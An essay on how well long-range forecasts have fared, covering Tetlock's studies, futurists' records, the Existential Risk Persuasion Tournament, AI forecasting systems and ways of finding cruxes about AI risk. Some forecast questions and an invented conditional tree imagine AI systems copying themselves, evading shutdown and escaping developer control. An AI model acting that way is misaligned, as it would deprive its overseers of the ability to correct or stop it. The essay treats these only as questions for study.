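Few other long-range forecasts allow comparisons like these. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much of value from the record of long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, later helped to fund the scoring of Tetlock's old forecasts.

Many forecasts were too vague. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. A forecast from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources for checking it gave different figures, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

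Even a precise forecast with good data can be hard to grade, because the grader has to decide how much error to allow. Forecasters predicted in 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, and it had about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast for carbon dioxide in 2000 was 380 parts per million, when the actual level was about 370.

Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters almost never gave probabilities, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but very overconfident if they claimed 90%. The predictions also usually lacked a simple alternative for comparison, such as extending the existing trend, so nobody can tell whether they were difficult. The forecasters had little reason to try hard, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who ran or paid for even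 the best-known exercises never checked the forecasts afterwards.

Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of old forecasts, hoping to improve on earlier work. The study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a given year, which led to some strange verdicts. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

Muehlhauser also quotes Tetlock's 2015 statement that, apart from lucky hits, there was no evidence of anyone predicting geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". The proliferation results now provide such evidence, though only for one subject. A reader commenting on *How feasible is long range forecasting* complained that people keep asking whether long-range forecasting is feasible as if a single yes or no had to cover every subject. The difference between the results for proliferation and borders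 supports the complaint.

### Grading the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well past writers had predicted developments resembling advances in AI. According to *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they had thought seriously about the future but were not famous simply for having been right. He asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to grade their predictions, and the two graded only those from the writers' nonfiction. Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky called the record mediocre, which he considered much better than hopeless.

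Dan Luu, a programmer, reached a much harsher verdict the same year. Luu took well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list and found that all of them had poor records. For contrast, Luu added a few people remembered as better forecasters.

| Predictor | Share correct | What the predictions relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Great faith in quantum physics, computers and biotechnology |
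| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 7% | Exponential progress continuing or speeding up |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | 10% | Extending existing trends, with less exaggeration |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | 50% | Deep knowledge of the software industry |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | Cautious bets against other people's bold claims |

Several other futurists, including Alvin Toffler and Buckminster Fuller, had made too few clear predictions for Luu to give a percentage.

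Luu and Arb reached different verdicts partly because they graded different people. But graders can also disagree enormously about the same predictions, depending on whether they accept near misses and generous readings. Kurzweil's admirers often cite an accuracy of 86%, which counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Luu checked the list that one of those admirers had cited and got 7%. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, traces Karnofsky's milder view of Kurzweil to two other assessments.

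Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thinking about the distant future is a waste of time, and a fair number of correct predictions is enough to show that it isn't. Luu wanted to know which methods deserve trust today, and a method that produces mostly false predictions doesn't, even if some come true.

The percentage of correct predictions is not enough to compare the forecasters, because it leaves out how confident they were and how hard the predictions were. Getting 7% right would be a good result for someone who had given each bold prediction a 10% chance. Caplan's perfect record is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because it comes mostly from betting that unlikely things would not happen.

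Luu's comments on how forecasters went wrong are more useful than the percentages. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. It was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up. Any reader could have checked these figures at the time. Kurzweil has since postponed the predicted date by more than a year for each year that passed. Luu found that poor predictors tended to apply one big idea to everything and rarely examined their past mistakes, while better ones knew their subject in depth and learned from their errors.

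This fits the success of the proliferation experts, but Luu chose the better predictors from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison. People with deep knowledge who made bad predictions are easy to forget. Tetlock avoided this problem by recruiting the experts first and waiting to see who was right.

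## Whether short-run accuracy identifies good long-run forecasters

The nuclear proliferation experts in Tetlock's study took 25 years to establish their modest lead over other forecasters. Anyone deciding today whose estimate of AI risk to trust needs a quicker test. An obvious one is to see who does best on questions that resolve within a few years, but this is useful only if people who are accurate on near questions are also accurate on distant ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), an experiment that may eventually show whether they are.

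### The tournament and its estimates

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament to forecast AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. According to a summary that Williams wrote with the institute, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams of only superforecasters or only experts. These teams later merged, and finally each merged team could read another team's arguments. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

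The institute paid participants for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030, and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions that would resolve later, it used an intersubjective score, which rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

The table gives each group's median estimates of the risk from AI, as summarised by Hadshar and the institute. The experts in the table are the 30 or so who specialised in AI.

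| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. Even so, both groups gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for preventing such disasters.

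Waiting will not show which group was right. If we treat each group's median as one person's forecast, reaching 2030 without an AI catastrophe would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003 (0.9999/0.9965). Even reaching 2100 without one would favor them by a factor of only 1.11 (0.9787/0.88).

The smallest numbers in the table may also depend on how the institute asked for them. According to a comment under the announcement, asking for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold in the institute's survey of the public. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among experts, who mostly had settled views, and superforecasters, who are used to thinking in probabilities.

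### Why months of argument changed few minds

The institute hoped that the two groups would learn from each other, but after four months neither had changed the other's views much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule, since people who share evidence should usually move closer together. It is less puzzling, the paper argues, if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome is likely to embarrass them soon. In support, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts.

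The first of these findings may have another explanation, since someone who expects the danger to come from much more capable systems will also make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. A lack of feedback could also explain why sceptics keep their low estimates, as well as why worried people keep their high ones.

Participants who commented on the announcement also blamed the format. One doubted that written comment threads were good enough for such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Another often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. A third suspected that belonging to a team had made people stubborn.

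The original gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% may partly reflect who took part, not just specialist knowledge. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risks.

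### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who typically scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

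Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

A good short-run score alone is not enough reason to trust someone's forecasts about 2100. A rule that assumes no change matched or beat skilled forecasters over two or three years, but it would always put the chance of human extinction at zero. A person could also earn a good short-run score by expecting little to change, and the score would not show how well that person judges when change will come.

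Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical participant to roughly the 84th percentile. The medians may have beaten the assumption of no change, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat the extended trend. A median offsets errors in opposite directions but cannot remove an error that nearly everyone shares, and nearly everyone in the tournament underestimated AI. A median also depends on who takes part. For extinction by AI, the pooled median of the 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts in the table would probably be close to the superforecasters' answer, because there were three times as many of them.

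The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What the missing correlation leaves open

The institute compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their long-run beliefs and found that accurate forecasters disagreed about the long run much as less accurate ones did. A reader therefore cannot choose between high and low estimates of AI risk by checking which side has been more accurate so far. Short-run skill may still help with long-run forecasting, but the institute could not test this because nobody yet knows who is accurate about 2100.

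The test was also weak. Thirty-eight questions are few, and many of their outcomes had causes in common. With so few questions, luck accounts for much of the difference between one participant's score and another's, especially when all of them are fairly skilled. Luck in the scores makes any real correlation look smaller:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting skill)

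Suppose the true correlation between skill and belief about AI risk is 0.3, and lasting skill accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores. The expected correlation between scores and belief is then 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. If skill and belief were unrelated, the correlation among 169 people would fall between about −0.15 and 0.15 95% of the time, so a study of this size could easily miss a moderate relationship.

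Averaging scores across all topics could also hide a relationship. If people who expect technology to advance quickly did well on AI and badly on climate technology, their overall scores would look ordinary.

Worried and unworried people also made similar short-run forecasts, and the outcomes of questions on which they agreed cannot favor either side. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes a finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the people most and least concerned about AI.

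Other forecasters with good records put the risk from AI higher than the XPT's superforecasters do. Hadshar cites an estimate of 1.9% for extinction by AI before 2100 from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. That is five times the superforecasters' median. Another commenter named Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety as top performers in a 2023 contest who put the risk higher than the average superforecaster does. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that they noticed the pattern more easily because they shared the view. Still, these examples are a reason not to assume that accurate forecasters in general share the superforecasters' low estimate.

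### The experts' lead on AI progress

The two groups' short-run forecasts differed most clearly on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
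| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four ratios multiply to about 65. Taken at face value, that would raise an undecided reader's confidence in the experts from 50% to 98%. But the experts had given each result less than a 50% chance. By the same arithmetic, someone who had given each a 60% chance would have beaten the experts by another factor of 65.

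All four results were largely caused by the rapid improvement of large language models, so learning that AI had done surprisingly well on MATH was a reason to expect surprises on MMLU too. Multiplying the ratios wrongly assumes that the results are independent. Suppose each group had believed that AI would either advance quickly and produce all four results, or advance slowly and produce none. Then there would be only one event to score. The experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, so the ratio would be about 2.5, and the reader's confidence in the experts would rise only to 72%.

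The truth is probably between these extremes. A mathematics olympiad and a reading test measure different things, and AI could have improved on one much sooner than on the other. If the four results together were as informative as two independent ones, the factor would be about 8, which would raise the reader's confidence to 89%. The institute could have measured the overlap by asking for new forecasts after each result, but the participants had stopped updating in 2022.

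The four questions are also the ones on which AI surprised people most, and on all of them the forecasters who expected faster progress were more accurate. On climate technology, expecting faster progress made forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

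Different experts answered the AI and climate questions, so the errors about hydrogen are weak evidence about what AI specialists know. But they are evidence against a general rule of trusting experts over superforecasters on technology. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate.

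Other evidence supports the view that AI experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both groups underestimated progress on MATH and similar tests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters were again further off than AI experts over the 18 months to October 2026.

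The experts' accuracy about the pace of AI does not show that they are right about extinction. After the tournament, some participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters in this group had originally given a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction by AI, and now gave 1%. The AI experts' median went from 2% to 6%. The follow-up question was worded slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but assuming that AGI arrives narrows the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives, and the forecasts of benchmark scores did not test judgment about that.

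The superforecasters evidently gave too little weight to rapid advances when they forecast AI progress, so they should raise their estimates of extinction somewhat. Their own conditional answers imply that they should not raise them to the experts' level. The medians were closer when the deadline was 2200 instead of 2100, at 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts, so part of the dispute is about how soon after AGI a disaster would come.

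More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One, again about capability, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If Bostrom does, the result will favor the experts by a factor of nine; if not, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09. The institute also plans to compare people's accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. This will test more directly whether skill carries over to longer horizons, though still not as far out as 2100.

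### AI systems with short-run records

AI systems, as well as people, now have good short-run forecasting records. These systems usually consist of a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a long process of research. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and the question will not resolve for 14 years.

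The institute's ForecastBench test scores such systems on questions that do resolve. Its scale gives 100 to someone who is always certain and right, and 50 to someone who always says 50%. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% probability to each of a list of events that all happened would score 68.9, which corresponds to an average Brier score of about 0.097.

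The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had extrapolated the trend and projected parity in November.

The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty to compare them. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the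 autumn of 2026.

Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where forecasters can see the current price. In *The copier line* (2026), Dominus shows that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, including the superforecasters' median, had beaten that price by a convincing margin after adjustment for the number of comparisons. A forecaster who copied the price would therefore have done about as well as the leaders on those questions.

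Metaculus provides a cleaner comparison because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, warns that some claims of parity may reflect leakage, in which a system finds information published after the date it is supposed to be forecasting from. Such leakage affects tests on past events but cannot explain results on questions whose answers nobody yet knew.

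### Where AI forecasters fall short or remain untested

AI systems, like the human superforecasters, have underestimated AI progress. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's model Claude announced the proof (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. If a proof found jointly with a person counts as AI solving the problem, the result favors a forecaster who said 20% over one who said 5% by a factor of only four. Alexander's case rests on the longer pattern, since top forecasters have underestimated AI progress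 every year, although some experts deny that there is anything to explain.

One possible reason is that AI systems can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis, where a person would have to rely on judgment. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks this is their main advantage. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, would need a week to do research that a system can do in half an hour. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. This thoroughness helps most when the future resembles the past, so it may help much less with forecasting AI, where progress has kept speeding up.

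For catastrophe forecasts, the main advantages of AI systems are speed and low cost. A panel of superforecasters can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, so nobody asks it hundreds of related questions. An AI system can estimate the probability of each step in an argument like Carlsmith's and update the estimates when the evidence changes. But AI systems are less independent of each other than human forecasters are, because many use the same few underlying models. If several systems all give a catastrophe a 1% chance, their agreement may provide little more evidence than a single forecast.

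One important weakness of AI systems is conditional forecasting, such as estimating the chance of an AI disaster if governments pass strict safety laws. When the institute tested them in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. A new test is due in a few months.

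Governments need to know what effect the laws would have, which even a perfect conditional forecast may not show. Countries might pass strict laws because they had already seen alarming accidents. Disasters would then be more common where such laws existed, even if the laws prevented some of them. To study whether AI systems can distinguish causation from correlation, the institute is having them forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they cannot do with a country.

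No current AI system has a record on questions that take ten years or more to resolve. By the time the question about colds resolves in 2040, the companies that answered it will probably have replaced their systems many times, so the result will be evidence about systems that are no longer used.

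## Choosing milestones that bear on the final event

Nobody yet has a record on questions about 2100, so most new evidence about AI forecasters will come from milestones. A milestone bears on catastrophe only through a forecaster's conditional probabilities: the chance of catastrophe if the milestone happens, and the chance if it does not. If M is the milestone, C is the catastrophe and the vertical bar means "given", then

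P(C) = P(C|M) × P(M) + P(C|not M) × (1 − P(M))

If the two conditional probabilities are equal, the milestone tells that forecaster nothing about the catastrophe, however dramatic it is.

Suppose forecasters A and B agree that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if AI systems learn to evade shutdown by 2030, and 1% if they do not. A gives the milestone an 80% chance and B gives it 10%. A's overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1%, or 16.2%, and B's is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.9%. Once they know whether the milestone happened, both should move to the same estimate, either 20% or 1%, so their disagreement disappears. The result also helps a reader compare them, because A gave the milestone 8 times the probability that B did, while B gave its absence 4.5 times the probability that A did.

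Now suppose A and B both give the milestone a 50% chance but disagree about what follows. A puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if the milestone happens and 2.4% if it does not, while B says 5% and 0.8%. Their overall chances of catastrophe are again 16.2% and 2.9%. This time they get the same score whether or not the milestone happens, so the result gives no reason to trust one more than the other. If it happens, the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe grows from 13.3 percentage points to 25.

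Forecasters who give different overall probabilities of a catastrophe may disagree about whether a milestone will happen or about what it would lead to, and the overall probabilities don't show which. Scoring the milestone can settle only the first kind of disagreement. For example, US oil production peaked when Hubbert predicted, but this did not show that he was right to expect a permanent decline afterwards.

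### What a crux is worth

A useful crux should be likely to change someone's estimate. But the average of the possible changes, counting rises as positive and falls as negative, is always zero, because today's estimate is already the weighted average of the two possible later ones. The simplest measure therefore ignores the direction of the change:

expected change = P(M) × |P(C|M) − P(C)| + (1 − P(M)) × |P(C|not M) − P(C)|

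When A and B disagree only about the milestone, the expected size of the change in A's estimate is 0.8 × 3.8 + 0.2 × 15.2, or 6.1 percentage points. For B, it is 0.1 × 17.1 + 0.9 × 1.9, or 3.4 points. A milestone scores well if its outcome is uncertain and the two outcomes would lead to very different estimates.

Percentage points make a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% look trivial, although the risk has doubled. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, therefore measure how much knowing the answer would improve someone's expected log score on the final question:

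expected improvement = P(M) × K(P(C|M), P(C)) + (1 − P(M)) × K(P(C|not M), P(C))

K(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here K is the expected benefit of saying q instead of p when q is correct. Rosenberg and colleagues also divide the result by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is the most any question could provide.

| Value of the milestone | To A | To B |
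|---|---|---|
| Expected change in estimate | 6.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Expected improvement in log score | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Share of the maximum possible | 7% | 23% |

The milestone would change B's estimate by fewer points, but it would remove a larger share of B's uncertainty because B was much less uncertain to begin with.

A different calculation shows whether a milestone would bring two people closer together:

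expected narrowing = gap now − [w × gap if M happens + (1 − w) × gap if it does not]

The weight w is a compromise between A's and B's probabilities for the milestone, which Rosenberg and colleagues calculate using the geometric mean of the odds. A's 80% is odds of 4 and B's 10% is odds of 1/9, so the geometric mean is 2/3, which corresponds to 40%. When A and B agree on how likely the final event would be after each milestone outcome, the gap falls to zero whether or not the milestone happens, so the expected narrowing is the full 13.3 points. When they agree about the milestone but not about what follows, the later gap is equally likely to be 25 points or 1.6, which averages 13.3, so the expected narrowing is zero. The expected narrowing can also be negative, in which case the two people should expect to disagree more once they know whether the milestone happened.

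### The search for cruxes about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used these measures in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

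The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small movement came from outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

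Each group could summarise the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they stayed so far apart. The definition of catastrophe covered only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it left out permanent disempowerment. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

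Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants spent about ten minutes each on, and four that they spent about an hour on. Participants gave the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if that event happened. The researchers used the formula for P(C) to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

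The table shows median answers for some of the events, all with deadlines around 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not fit the formula exactly. The last column gives the expected effect on the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, on a log scale.

| Event | Chance of event: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk if yes, if no | Disagreement |
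|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% | 5.4% smaller |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% | 2.1% smaller |
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% | 0.6% smaller |
| American economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% | Almost unchanged |
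| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.1% | 1.6% larger |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 10.3% larger |

The mathematics question shows how little an impressive milestone can matter to the final forecast. The list of problems included the Riemann hypothesis, which AI has since helped to prove. A panel would have to decide whether the key ideas came from AI. If they did, the result favors the median sceptic over the median concerned participant by a factor of two. But by their own answers, it should barely change either one's forecast of catastrophe.

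### How much the best crux would settle

The question about AI copying itself and evading shutdown did the most to narrow the disagreement between the two sides. The Institute compared all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, and some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of them. The evaluator would be METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group.

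In one typical pair, Blake (a sceptic) put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points (both names are pseudonyms). Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find these abilities and Yael gave 31.5%, so the compromise weight is 22%. If evaluators find them, Yael would move to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they do not, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move, leaving a gap of about 19 points. The weighted average is 21.7 points, so the best crux in the study would narrow the gap by about one point on average. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly smaller remaining gap of 21.48 points because they apply the 5.35% reduction on the log scale to the gap in percentage points.

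Most of the expected agreement would therefore come from the concerned group becoming less worried if nothing alarming turned up. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if something did, but they thought this so unlikely that it adds little to the average. If we use the concerned group's probabilities for the event, the sceptics' expected improvement in log score is about 120 times as large. Sceptics could therefore learn much more from a crux than they expect if they have underestimated how likely it is.

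An event can have a low crux value because it is unlikely and still be an important warning. If AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. The median sceptic gave this only about a 0.25% chance, so it ranked low as a crux. A government would still want to know in advance that sceptics would regard such disasters as a reason for alarm.

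Low estimates also limit how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot coherently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% accounts for the whole 0.1%. So a forecaster with a low estimate may be willing to change it and still have no crux that looks valuable.

Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group would respond strongly if the five safety researchers changed theirs, while the median sceptic would not respond at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating such a change as a sign of new evidence, not simply following their peers. Either way, these questions leave out what the new evidence would be, so they are less useful to an outsider than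 a test of what AI systems can do.

The rankings are uncertain because each group had only 11 people. When the researchers resampled the participants to imitate other possible groups, the order of many questions changed. The finding that no single question closed much of the gap is more secure than any question's exact rank.

### Disagreements that 2030 will not settle

The two sides agreed about one major milestone. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Reaching that milestone would therefore provide almost no evidence about which side forecasts better.

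Concerned participants and sceptics disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that society would respond to early signs of danger. Concerned participants thought advanced AI could easily acquire goals that conflict with human survival, and that people might have little time to react.

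The gap was much smaller for forecasts that covered a thousand years and a wider set of outcomes. The table gives the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

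Much of the dispute is therefore about when the danger comes. A century without an AI catastrophe would be strong evidence against the concerned group's timing, but it would not show that the sceptics were right about AI being safe in the long run, because most of them did not think it was.

The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Sceptics thought extinction would require every step in a long chain of events to go wrong, and they doubted untested theories. Concerned participants thought a long chain of things had to go right for humanity to survive, and they compared AI to the arrival of humans, which drove many large mammals extinct. Such differences can make even a large result hard to interpret. Ten participants said that world economic growth of more than 15% in some year before 2070 would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower the risk, and four said it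 would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near.

### Several milestones at once

Several of these events may have happened by 2030, and the answers about single events do not show their combined effect. Karger and colleagues suggest choosing a cluster of early signs that are each closely related to the final outcome but not to one another. In 2015, for example, experts named three signs that AI might cause major disruption to white-collar work by about 2040. In a conditional tree, forecasters also give new probabilities after each possible result. The Institute's Conditional Trees project uses AI experts' forecasts to build trees that are as informative as possible about AI risk. Participants in the adversarial collaboration considered some of the cruxes those experts had proposed.

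In an invented tree, the two milestones are that AI systems evade shutdown in tests and that an AI system escapes its developer's control.

| Evades shutdown in tests? | Escapes control? | Chance of this branch | Chance of catastrophe in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 30% |
| Yes | No | 15% | 6% |
| No | Yes | 7% | 4% |
| No | No | 63% | 1% |

The overall risk is 6.3%. It rises to 18% if all we know is that AI evades shutdown in tests, and to about 22% if all we know is that one escapes control. If we know both, the tree gives 30%. Treating them as independent evidence and multiplying their effects on the odds would give about 47%. This is too high because a system that evades shutdown in tests is also more likely to escape, so the two results partly repeat the same information.

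A tree also helps people choose the next question. Learning whether AI escapes moves the estimate from 18% to either 30% or 6% if AI has already evaded shutdown, and from 1.3% to either 4% or 1% if it hasn't. But the number of branches doubles with every yes-or-no milestone, so ten milestones would require 1,024 final estimates. In practice, people have to leave out most branches and concentrate on the ones that could change their minds.

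### Betting reputations on the result

Agreeing on a milestone is not enough if the losing side can later dismiss it as irrelevant. Tetlock and colleagues propose reputational bets in which rival schools state beforehand how much each result should change their views. They also propose keeping "Lakatosian scorecards" to encourage both sides to honour the bets. The scorecards are named after Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who distinguished theories that successfully predict new facts from those whose supporters only explain away failures.

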